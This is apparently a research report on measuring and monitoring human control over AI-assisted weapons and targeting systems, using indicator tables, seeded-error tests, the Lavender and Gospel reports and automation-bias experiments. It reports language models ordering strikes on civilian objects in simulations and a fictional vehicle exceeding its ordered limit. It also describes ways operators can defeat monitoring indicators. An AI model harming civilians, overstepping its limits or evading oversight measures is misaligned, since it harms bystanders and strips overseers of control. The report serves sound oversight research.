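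The scale is useful to a monitor because its first three levels distinguish degrees of control that all keep a person in the loop. If officers used to choose among several targets and now approve one at a time, the official description stays the same but the level changes from 2 to 3. However, people have to assign the levels, and two monitors could easily classify the same attack differently. Amoroso and Tamburrini place a salvo of missiles at level 1 if a person has picked out a specific line of tanks, even though the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They treat the Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a box drawn by its operator, as a borderline case. Monitors therefore need written rules for classifying attacks before they start counting.

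A change can show up under one account of human control and not under another. Loitering munitions are aircraft that circle over an area and dive into a target. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) gives flight times from 15 minutes to six hours for selected models that attack people. Suppose an army replaces a 15-minute model with a six-hour one, and a person still approves only the launch. The level on the scale stays the same, although Amoroso and Tamburrini would object more strongly to the six-hour model, and the commander is as easy to identify as before. But the limit on flight time is 24 times as long, and what the operator knew at launch may be badly out of date when the weapon strikes.

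### A table of indicators

A monitor still has to turn the conditions in these accounts into measurements. The table shows one way to do this. A seeded error is a recommendation that testers know is wrong and mix into an exercise.

| Condition | Indicator | Source of data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the weapon | Longest flight time and largest search area, both permitted and actual | Mission plans, system settings, flight logs | The limits stay the same while the weapon moves to a more crowded area |
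| Limits on the environment | Share of attacks with a fresh check for civilians | Mission logs, stored images | Staff tick the box without looking properly |
| Adequate supervision | Weapons and consoles per operator | Duty rosters | The roster is full, but the people on it are inexperienced or busy elsewhere |
| Functional understanding | Share of operators who correctly predict what the system will do in unfamiliar cases | Simulator tests | Crews learn the test cases |
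| Situational understanding | Share of correct answers about the target area when testers pause an exercise | Exercise records | Communications work better in exercises than in war |
| Capacity to scrutinise | Share of seeded errors that operators catch | Exercise logs | Operators who suspect a test look harder, and one who rejects everything catches every error |
| Time to decide | Review time for each recommendation, including the shortest | System timestamps | A slow operator may be distracted and a fast one skilled |
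| Ability to abort | Share of stop commands that take effect before impact | Trials, exercise logs | Operators in a trial are ready to press the button |
| Tracking | Share of simulations in which the system responds correctly to a changed fact, such as an arriving ambulance | Test reports | Testers include only the facts they thought of |
| Tracing | Share of sampled attacks for which reviewers can name a responsible person who understood the system | Approval records, interviews | A signature shows who approved, and people may overstate afterwards what they knew |
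| Level of control | Share of attacks at each of the five levels | Records of system modes and approvals | A two-second approval counts the same as a ten-minute one |

A monitor with little money cannot collect all of this, so it should start with the measures that best fit the human's purpose. Bode lists several purposes that people have proposed, including keeping someone accountable, correcting the system's errors, acting as a fail-safe in an emergency, slowing decisions down and protecting human dignity. If an officer is there to slow decisions down, her review time measures her success fairly directly. If she is there to correct errors, a long review means little unless she finds them. Dignity is the hardest to measure. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that a human being, not a machine, should make life-and-death decisions, and a record can show that someone made the decision but not how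 seriously they took it.

Some misleading readings come from people adapting to the measurement. If commanders reward long reviews, an operator can look at a target for ten seconds and wait nine minutes before pressing the button. The share of seeded errors she catches would expose this, so each indicator should be paired with another that the same trick does not improve. A rise in rejected recommendations is not necessarily good either, because an operator who trusts a machine too little can ignore correct information. Boulanin and colleagues list the Vincennes as a case of too little trust.

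Averages can hide the worst cases. Suppose an officer spends ten minutes on each of 90 targets and ten seconds on each of another ten. Her average is about nine minutes, but one target in ten got almost no review. If those ten all came in during the month's only heavy attack, the average also hides the conditions in which control failed. It is therefore better to report the shortest times, and the times under the heaviest load, beside the average. For the same reason, a monitor should not combine all the indicators into one score, since better paperwork on responsibility could offset a drop in the number of errors operators catch.

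The source of the data matters as much as the indicator. Checking a weapon against a list of required features, such as the one in the Senate committee's draft law, can show that it has a stop button but not that operators can use it in time. Makers' descriptions are even weaker evidence. STM, which makes the Kargu-2 loitering munition, once advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", according to Bode. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces linked to the Libyan government had used the weapon to attack without human supervision. STM then said that an operator fully performed its missions. Records of which mode soldiers used would settle such a dispute, but outsiders seldom get them.

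### Measuring each attack or the whole chain

Most of these indicators describe an attack, or an exercise that imitates one, but people also influence the outcome long before that. In 2018 the UN group of experts on autonomous weapons divided a weapon's life into phases, from early study through development, testing and legal review, training and mission planning to the attack and a later assessment. Engineers decide what the sensors can recognise, planners draw the search area, and instructors decide what operators learn about the system's faults.

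The Dutch government has defended the "wider loop" view, in which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this can work against fixed targets known in advance. Control at the planning stage helps much less when targets appear during the mission, because the weapon then operates without restraint after launch and civilians may have arrived since the planners looked. Boulanin and colleagues argue, as do Bode and Watts, that earlier human involvement cannot replace control at the point of use, where somebody can judge the circumstances of that attack.

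They are right about what protects the people near a target, but a monitor who measures only individual attacks can miss a loss of control that occurs earlier. Suppose human analysts pick 20 likely targets from 1,000 objects detected by sensors, and an officer spends 24 minutes reviewing each target. Software then takes over the analysts' work. The officer still receives 20 targets and spends 24 minutes on each, so every measurement of her review stays the same. But no person now decides which of the 1,000 objects she sees, and she can no longer ask an analyst why one looked suspicious. Bode has such decision-support systems in mind when she recommends stating what each person is supposed to achieve throughout a system's life, not only at the point of use.

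The opposite mistake is to measure only the chain of reviews, training and approvals. An inspector might find that the lawyers had reviewed the weapon, the crew had passed its course and an officer of the right rank had signed the mission plan, yet not learn that the sailor at the Phalanx panel had taken on a second console. This kind of erosion appeals to a busy unit because it saves effort without changing any document an inspector would check.

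The two approaches can also give different answers about the same change. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), a general paper on the concept, argues that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. After the Patriot shootdowns, the air force gained a say over each firing but the crew's understanding hardly improved, so human control rose at headquarters and stayed about the same at the console. Each indicator should therefore specify whose control it measures.

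A practical compromise is to measure regularly at the point of use and keep a dated list of changes made in earlier phases, such as a new software version, a wider definition of a valid target, a shorter training course or a smaller crew. Each listed change would prompt new tests. This takes far less work than monitoring every phase continuously, but it misses changes that nobody thinks worth listing.

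### Whether the concept is too vague

Some critics doubt that anyone can measure "meaningful human control", because states have not agreed on what it means. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN expert group now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. Amoroso and Tamburrini see the vagueness of "meaningful" as a diplomatic advantage because it lets governments that disagree keep talking, but that advantage does not help anyone trying to monitor control.

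Despite the disagreement, Hepworth and colleagues draw on two reviews of existing definitions and find four common elements: the operator has adequate training and information; the operator has the means and enough time to intervene; the system is predictable and thoroughly tested; and someone is accountable for the system throughout its life. Each element has at least one indicator in the table.

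A monitor can detect erosion without deciding where meaningful control begins. If operators caught 80 percent of seeded errors last year and catch 40 percent this year, their capacity to scrutinise the machine has probably fallen. But without a threshold, an official can still call 40 percent appropriate, so a threshold should be agreed before the figures come in.

### Whether control belongs to an organisation

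Another complaint is that meaningful human control focuses too much on one person at a screen. Armed forces divide decisions among planners, lawyers, intelligence staff and commanders. Hepworth and colleagues argue that the use of a weapon always follows from a chain of human decisions, so there is always a chain of responsibility. An officer who does not understand the software may rely on a specialist who does, in which case testing the officer alone would underestimate what the unit can do.

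This is a good reason to test whole teams and to ask who holds which piece of knowledge, but it does not show that the unit as a whole has control. Each person may assume that someone else has checked the target, and the specialist may be asleep when the recommendation arrives. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how, after an unlawful attack, the commander could blame an unforeseeable error while the engineers and reviewers each pointed to their limited role. All of them might be telling the truth. The useful measurement is whether the right information reaches a person who can still stop the attack. Exercises with the full team can show this better than an organisation chart.

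### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues, from Australian universities and RAND Australia, want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". In military usage, command includes authority and responsibility for the mission, while control is the narrower matter of how subordinates carry it out. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which commanders state the purpose, limits and intended result, and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would give orders to capable machines in the same way.

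They have serious reasons. An enemy can jam the radio link that continuous supervision depends on, and a machine that waits for a person at every step loses the speed the army bought it for. Armies also already assign responsibility through the chain of command.

In the main example from Hepworth and colleagues, which is fictional, an unmanned vehicle is carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to notify her if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle tries to report this, gets no connection and takes the detour anyway. When the message arrives, the commander approves. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show.

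That seems sensible for a rescue. In an attack, the same sequence would mean that a weapon had exceeded its limit and a person had approved the strike too late to prevent it. Control could also begin to erode under this standard. If commanders routinely approve detours of 7 percent, the real limit is no longer 5 percent, even though nobody has changed the order.

A monitor could still use the proposal's suggestion of tracking how often machines exceed their orders, how often commanders approve this afterwards and how the limits change over time. These figures would be valuable wherever a weapon operates out of contact. But they cannot replace the indicators of what a person understood. The proposal is weakest here because it relies on a shared understanding between commander and machine, which Hepworth and colleagues admit researchers have measured only on the human side, mostly with questionnaires.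 Nobody has defined what the machine's understanding would be, let alone measured it. Until someone does, meaningful human command would be harder to monitor than the standard it is meant to replace.

### Control at machine speed

The political theorist Elke Schwarz questions whether meaningful control of such weapons is possible, because people can take in, know and decide only so much when they work with fast machines and large amounts of data. An article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks argues that control is sometimes an illusion that distracts from better ways to make these weapons safe. Its example is a ship's self-defence system in autonomous mode, which reacts faster than any human.

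The argument is correct for that example. A sailor with six seconds will catch few seeded errors, and a monitor should record that nobody has meaningful control over the individual shot. The monitor can still measure the decision to switch the gun to automatic by recording who made it, how long the gun stayed in that mode and what else was flying nearby. As with the Phalanx, measuring that decision is a reasonable substitute for measuring control over each shot only for short periods away from civilian traffic.

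Schwarz's doubts are more troubling for attacks on land and for decision-support systems, where the military can often choose the speed. An army that produces 240 recommendations in a shift could produce 20 instead, or assign more officers to review all 240. If operators at the higher pace catch hardly any seeded errors, the test has shown that human approval in the unit is close to a formality. The greater danger is that the army publishes only a flattering figure, such as human approval of 100 percent of targets, and leaves out how many errors those humans caught.

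## Measuring how operators review machine recommendations

Operators who approve every machine recommendation may be checking each one carefully or not at all. Four measurements help to tell which: the time they spend on each recommendation, the share they reject, the share of reviews in which they open other evidence, and the share of deliberately planted errors they catch. Software can log the first three during ordinary work. Planting errors requires an exercise, which takes more resources, but the results come closest to showing whether an operator would stop a real mistake.

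### Time per review

Review time runs from when a recommendation appears on the screen to when the reviewer approves or rejects it. A monitor without access to the logs can calculate an upper limit on the average review time from the number of staff, the length of the shift and the number of recommendations.

In a hypothetical unit, ten reviewers who each work eight hours have 10 × 8 × 3,600 = 288,000 seconds between them. If the software produces 960 recommendations in that time, they can spend an average of at most 300 seconds on each. If a new version produces 14,400, the maximum falls to 20 seconds. The real averages would be lower because reviewers take breaks and have other duties. Control has fallen even though no rule has changed, nobody ordered shorter reviews, and a qualified person still approves every target. To restore the 300-second maximum, the unit would need 150 reviewers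 or would have to return to 960 recommendations.

A similar calculation is possible for a real system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an account of the Maven Smart System, American software that helps to find targets. Using it, 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. If both handled the same number of targets, the human working time per target fell by about 99 percent. Much of the lost work may have been clerical work that people no longer need to do, such as copying coordinates between systems, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it was scrutiny.

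Review time can overstate or understate how carefully someone examined a target. It overstates this when a reviewer leaves a target open while she answers the telephone, and understates it when she studies ten targets for an hour and then approves them all in a burst. Logging scrolling, zooming and switching between files helps with both problems. The log should also cover everyone who handles a target, because a second officer may need only a minute if an analyst has already spent an hour on it. A monitor should compare times only for the same kind of target, since a tank in an open field takes less time to confirm than a man in an apartment block.

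### Share of recommendations rejected

The rejection rate is easy to collect, provided that the log also counts recommendations that reviewers send back for more work or allow to expire. It is harder to interpret because it depends on the machine as well as the reviewers. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers reject, and *f* the share of correct ones that they reject by mistake, the rejection rate *r* is:

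r = e × c + (1 − e) × f

The table applies this formula to an invented unit whose rejection rate drops from almost 10 percent to less than 4 percent.

| Situation | Machine's errors (e) | Errors caught (c) | Correct ones rejected (f) | Rejection rate (r) | Wrong recommendations approved, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 80% | 2% | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| The machine has improved | 2% | 80% | 2% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
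| The reviewers have stopped looking | 10% | 20% | 2% | 3.8% | 8.0% |

An official who sees only the rejection rate could not tell whether a unit has a better machine or inattentive reviewers, although the unit with inattentive reviewers approves 20 times as many wrong targets. To distinguish the two, a monitor needs an independent estimate of the machine's errors. A second team can provide one by re-examining a random sample of recommendations using the original evidence, without knowing what the software or the reviewers concluded.

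A high rejection rate can indicate algorithm aversion, the tendency to discard a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example and write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. According to the Pentagon's investigation, however, the crew was responsible for identifying it.

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, gives a clearer case in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025). F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the computer sets the angle of climb better than they do and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn argues that putting a human in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. Her example is convincing for launches because the navy sees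 within seconds whether each one succeeded and can learn how reliable the computer is, but a targeting unit may never find out that it struck the wrong person.

### Share of reviews in which other evidence was opened

Access logs record which files a reviewer opened before deciding. A monitor can use them to calculate the share of reviews in which she opened anything beyond the summary on her screen, such as drone footage, an intercepted call or an analyst's report.

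The monitor has to define "other evidence" before counting how often reviewers consult it. If the software recommends a house because a militant's phone is there, the phone's location history only repeats the reason for the recommendation. Recent footage of the house, or a report from someone who knows the occupants, could contradict the recommendation. Without such a definition, a reviewer could be counted as checking other evidence after opening three files on every target, even if none came from an independent source.

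Reviewers may open a file without reading it, especially if the software requires a click before it accepts an approval. A low share of reviews with opened files is not always alarming either, because a well-designed screen may already show the footage beside the recommendation, and some reviewers check by telephone. It helps to compare rejection rates. If reviewers who open other evidence reject recommendations no more often than those who do not, the evidence may be having little effect. This comparison is rough because reviewers probably open more files in doubtful cases.

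### Share of seeded errors caught

A seeded-error test measures *c* and *f* in the formula directly. Testers take old cases whose facts they have established and alter some of them. They might move a target to the house next door, use a location that is two days old, or substitute a man with the same name. They mix the altered cases with correct ones and send them to reviewers through the usual software, at the usual pace. They then count how many seeded errors and how many correct recommendations the reviewers rejected.

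Both counts are necessary because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Subtracting *f* from *c* gives a score of zero both to her and to someone who approves everything. The reviewers in the first row of the table would score 80 − 2 = 78 points.

Units should run the test in an exercise, because a seeded error that a reviewer misses in a live system could lead to a strike on innocent people. An exercise is less realistic, since reviewers look harder when they suspect a test. They will suspect one if half the recommendations are wrong when the usual share is one in 50, so seeded errors need to be rare, which makes the test long. If 2 percent of the recommendations are seeded errors, a test with 50 errors needs 2,500 recommendations. At 300 seconds each, these take one reviewer about 26 eight-hour shifts. A unit could divide the work among its reviewers, or use fewer errors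 and accept a less certain result.

The choice of errors in the test matters as much as their number. Some should be detectable from the evidence reviewers have, because only these test their attention. Others should be undetectable from that evidence. If nobody catches these, the unit needs another source of information, as the Patriot crew did in 2003, because better reviewers would not help. The test should also include the machine's most common mistakes, since an excellent score without them may show very little about how well reviewers catch errors in practice.

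### The Gospel

Two investigations by the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call describe how officers reviewed targets during the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. One, *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. It describes the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), an AI system that recommends buildings to strike.

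Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. A former intelligence officer said that a person looked at each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Someone from the unit that prepared targets described working quickly from a checklist, without time to examine targets in depth, and said that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. None of the sources gave a review time in seconds or an error rate.

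The army says it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021. It has not said how many of these targets came from the Gospel, so the figures reflect the pressure on reviewers but not how they dealt with it. The army said that the system produced targets quickly by improving accurate intelligence, and that it minimized harm to civilians. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports both this claim and the doubts of critics, who called the system unproven at best.

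### Lavender

Lavender marks people instead of buildings. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) describes how it worked, based on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war. The software compared data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored nearly everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone whose score passed a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the system had marked as many as 37,000 people.

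About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that the system was right in 90 percent of cases. The army then approved it for general use. From then on, officers did not have to look at the original intelligence or ask why the system had chosen a man. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he spent 20 seconds on each target, checking that the person was male, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. The expected harm to bystanders was then checked separately.

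If B.'s account is right, the four measurements would have differed in how well they exposed the problem. The review time would have stood out at once. The rejection rate would have shown how often Lavender marked women, which is weak evidence of how often it marked the wrong men. Reviewers did consult something, since they listened for a male or female voice, but this was no evidence of membership in Hamas. A seeded-error test could have missed the problem completely, because B. might have scored 100 percent if the testers had planted only women. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, and checking the person's sex would miss nearly all of these.

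B.'s account also differs from the calculation with ten reviewers, where the number of recommendations alone forced the time per review down to 20 seconds. He said he handled dozens of targets a day, and at 20 seconds each, 90 targets take half an hour. He presumably had other work, but the reviews seem to have been short mainly because of a decision that junior suspects did not deserve more time. Another officer defended that decision, saying that in war you accept the machine's margin of error and "live with it".

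Some of what the officers describe is erosion in the strict sense. B. recalled that they at first checked whether the machine had made a mistake, but stopped because it was usually right. He said that on days with too few targets, they attacked people with lower scores. One source added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Lowering the threshold probably brought in more wrong targets, so the 90 percent accuracy from the original sample may no longer have applied. Reviewers would still have worked the same way.

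### The army's answer and what remains unconfirmed

The Israel Defence Forces (IDF) told +972 that it did not use AI to incriminate people and that an analyst had to examine each target independently. The Guardian, which had also reported on Lavender, published the IDF's reply in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF began by saying that some of the claims were "baseless in fact". It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. UPI (2024) reported that an army spokesman then defended the use of Lavender in public.

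The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that +972 obtained. In it, the head of an army data science centre described a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, and said that the army had used it in 2021. He also insisted that people "of flesh and blood" made the decisions. The reply to the Guardian mostly explains what army directives require of analysts, whereas the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be true. Logs of review times and opened files would settle much of the dispute, but outsiders do not have them.

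Several points remain open:

- **The 20 seconds.** This figure comes from one officer, although others also described a single quick check. Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They cite a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin and attribute the results to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The two explanations overlap, because +972's sources also say that the army knowingly accepted a share of errors.
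- **The 37,000 people.** This was a peak that moved with the threshold, and it counts people marked, not people attacked. A commentary from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, nevertheless turned it into "at least 37,000" recommendations.
- **The 10 percent.** Nobody outside the army knows how the staff judged the sample. They asked whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, and the officers disagreed about what that meant. One said that the training data had included civil defence workers. Multiplying 37,000 by 10 percent therefore does not give a number of civilians killed.
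- **The duration.** One officer said that the mass bombing of junior suspects took place only in the first week or two, but the approval to rely on Lavender reportedly came after about two weeks. Another source said that the list of people to track grew a few weeks later still.

Later findings concern the quality of the systems more than the behaviour of the reviewers. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The group wrote in *Gaza*, its news release on the findings, that it had sent the army detailed questions in May 2024 and received no reply. An analyst for RUSI, a British defence think tank, wrote in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that he had at first thought the Gospel played a limited part, but concluded after the reports on Lavender that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy.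 Bad data would raise the share of wrong recommendations, which makes careful review more important, but none of this confirms how long the reviews took.

### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can measure what the interviews could not, because the experimenters know which recommendations are wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries in North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania. In Russia and China they surveyed only city dwellers.

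Each participant had to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's from features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with only 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice was randomly assigned to be right or wrong, and to come from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst who had undergone extensive testing and training or was still in training. In a few rounds they received no advice.

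Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. They probably did so more often when the advice contradicted them, since the 23 percent includes rounds in which it agreed with their first answer. They switched more often in difficult rounds and less often if they had done well during practice. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer on an algorithm's advice. The chance was 25 percent for people with a modest background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. They interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know.

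Like the rejection rate, switching does not distinguish participants who accept good advice from those who give in to bad advice, so the curve shows who relied on the algorithm more but only suggests who relied on it too much.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched answers about 60 percent as often as the civilians, though the study reports the rates as 14 and 23 percent in its summary tables and as 6.5 and 11.6 percent in its text. To measure automation bias itself, they counted the cases in which a participant abandoned a first answer to follow incorrect advice from the algorithm. They used only the easier rounds, in which everyone could see enough to find the right answer.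 They conclude that the cadets were less prone to bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

The researchers suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of the practice aircraft, while the civilians identified 52 percent, about the same as guessing. Someone who can recognise the aircraft needs less advice from any source. The civilians had also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were volunteers from a compulsory course, and 236 of the 529 students invited took part.

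Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when they read that it was still in training. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The label had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the result deserves more caution than Kahn and colleagues give it when they regard it as a sign of justified confidence. In real life, responding to evidence of testing would often be sensible, and it protects officers well if the testing was honest. But it leaves them more exposed than others if a manufacturer exaggerated the testing.

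Language models create a different problem for reviewers because they can propose whole courses of action. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acting for states in 90 simulated crises. All three ordered attacks on civilian objects in some simulations. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models' average civilian harm score, a simulated casualty count, rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in it. Their makers have since replaced all three with newer models.

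No human reviewed this advice, so the study shows how often a machine can be wrong but not how many people would notice. It is still useful for designing seeded-error tests. When a unit switches models, its rejection rate may change even if its reviewers stay the same. Testers should plant errors both early and late in an exercise. Drinkall points out that military plans rarely have one right answer, so seeded errors have to be plain violations, such as a strike on a hospital that nobody is using for military purposes.

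### From the laboratory to combat

The percentages from these experiments do not predict what a targeting unit would do. Half of the advice in the experiments was wrong, compared with the one in ten that +972's sources reported for Lavender. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people miss more errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of good recommendations may therefore be less alert than a participant who has seen ten of mixed quality. The cadets also finished the survey in a median of 12 minutes, which is too short for boredom or habit to develop.

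Nobody in the survey was under orders, either, whereas B. said that his superiors shouted at the officers to bring them more targets. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites research that automation bias grows under pressure and stress, and warns that the human in the loop may be "ornamental". B. also had a reason to rely on the machine that no survey would capture. He trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before, and said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October. He may have been right about the soldier, but a machine that feels no grief can still choose the wrong target.

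Some differences might make reviewers in combat more careful than the participants. Horowitz and Kahn cite research that people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise, and professional analysts know their subject better than members of the public know aircraft. The net effect probably varies from unit to unit. The experiments are more useful for their method, which shows that planting wrong advice at random can reveal differences between groups of reviewers. An army could do the same with its own staff and software and a realistic error rate.

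### What training and interface design can restore

Training can teach reviewers how a system fails and give them practice in catching its errors. For Lavender, that would have meant learning that phones change hands and how to check who was carrying one. Kahn argues that armed forces are well placed to provide this training because they control how their users are trained and they test their systems thoroughly. The cadets' results are encouraging, but they do not show which part of an officer's education helped, or whether the cadets would do as well after a year in a targeting unit.

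A short course may not be enough. If the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found also applies to individuals, an hour's introduction to AI could move a sceptical reviewer towards the middle of the range, where people rely on the machine most. This is only a possibility, because they compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone through a course. A seeded-error test before the course and another some months later would be an easy way to check.

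An interface can make it easier or harder for operators to skip checking a recommendation. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt users to question a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations of the machine's reasoning can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. A screen for a Lavender-like system might therefore show when someone last confirmed who owns a phone and which facts count against the recommendation, instead of a score of 92 and a sentence justifying it.

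In another design, reviewers give their own judgement before they see the machine's. Participants in both experiments worked in this order, but neither study compared it with the reverse, so they do not show how much it helps. In a targeting unit, the reviewer would already know that the software had picked each person she reviewed. Mixing in people the software had not picked would hide this, but would give her more cases to review in the same shift.

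Training and design cannot supply evidence that nobody has collected, protect a reviewer whose commander judges her by the number of targets she approves, or give reviewers more time. Suppose that the unit with 14,400 recommendations locks the approval button for the first minute of every review. Its ten reviewers could then handle at most 4,800 in a shift, and the unit would need 30 reviewers to handle all 14,400. Its commander would have to find more reviewers, accept fewer targets or have the lock removed, and each of these would be a decision that somebody made and could be asked to defend.

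## Telling a slow decline from chance

A single seeded-error test measures how many planted mistakes a unit's operators catch in one month. Erosion happens over many months, and the results also vary by chance. To detect a decline, a monitor has to repeat the test, compare each result with the same baseline, and add up differences that are individually too small to distinguish from chance.

### Why a fixed baseline is needed

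A hypothetical targeting unit reviews 50 seeded errors every month. In month 0, the baseline, its operators miss 5 of them. Their attention then slips a little each month, so the expected number of misses rises by 0.5 a month, to 5.5 in month 1 and 10 in month 10.

Chance alone produces much larger changes than this. If operators have a 10 percent chance of missing each error, the monthly number of misses has a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 2.1. The difference between two such months has a standard deviation of about 3, six times the expected rise. The unit would need almost 15,000 seeded errors a month to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise from two consecutive months at the usual 5 percent significance level.

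An officer who compares each month with the one before can dismiss each change as chance. He will usually be right, yet after ten months his operators are missing twice as many errors as at the start.

Comparing month 10 with month 0 is better but still doesn't rule out chance. With 10 misses against 5, the combined miss rate is 15 percent, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.15 × 0.85 × 2/50), or about 7 percentage points. The miss rates differ by 10 points, so z, the difference divided by its standard error, is about 1.4. Statisticians usually want a z of about 2.

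Medical researchers call a similar problem bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the current one. If treatment B passes against treatment A, and C later passes against B, C may be much worse than A even though no trial has failed. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (2020) illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent less effective than the original standard of care. *A victim of its own progress* (2026), a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the permitted loss at least partly on the older drug's original trials against a placebo. The equivalent for a targeting unit is to keep comparing later months with month 0.

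### The cumulative sum chart

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page described a chart that adds up small differences from a baseline. For the targeting unit, the formula could be:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + misses − 7)

S(t), the chart's value in month t, starts at zero. Each month the monitor adds the new misses and subtracts an allowance of 7, which is the baseline of 5 plus a margin of 2 for bad luck. If the result is negative, she records zero. If it is above 8, she treats it as an alarm and investigates.

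| Month | Expected misses | Misses − 7 | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 10.5 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in month 10, when a direct comparison with the baseline month is still inconclusive. Real results would be whole numbers scattered around this path, so the alarm could come earlier or later. One bad month is unlikely to trigger the alarm, because it would take 16 misses in a month to push the chart from zero to above 8.

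The chart never goes below zero because a surgeon's good years would otherwise build up credit that could offset a later decline. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, show this effect in simulations that compare a cumulative sum chart with a running total of expected minus actual deaths, which allows such credit. In one simulation, 10 percent of patients normally died, but six died in a row just before the hundredth patient. At the hundredth patient, the cumulative sum chart was past its limit in every run, while the running total was past its limit in only 32 percent of runs.

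### False alarms and delay

The margin determines which changes the chart detects fastest. Lecture slides from the University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommend setting it to half the size of the change to be detected. A margin of 2 therefore suits a lasting rise of 4 misses, from 5 to 9. A smaller margin detects smaller changes sooner but makes false alarms from chance more likely.

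The threshold involves a similar trade-off. The next table compares four settings for the same unit. Its last column assumes a stable unit, whose operators always have a 10 percent chance of missing each error, independently of the other errors.

| Allowance | Alarm above | Alarm on the expected path | Average time to a false alarm in a stable unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | Month 10 | More than 200 years |
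| 7 | 4 | Month 8 | About 12 years |
| 6 | 8 | Month 8 | About 18 years |
| 6 | 4 | Month 6 | About 3 years |

The first setting is stricter than necessary for a single unit. An army that monitors 100 stable units might still prefer it, because false alarms would come only about once every two years across all 100. With an allowance of 7 and a threshold of 4, the army would get about eight a year.

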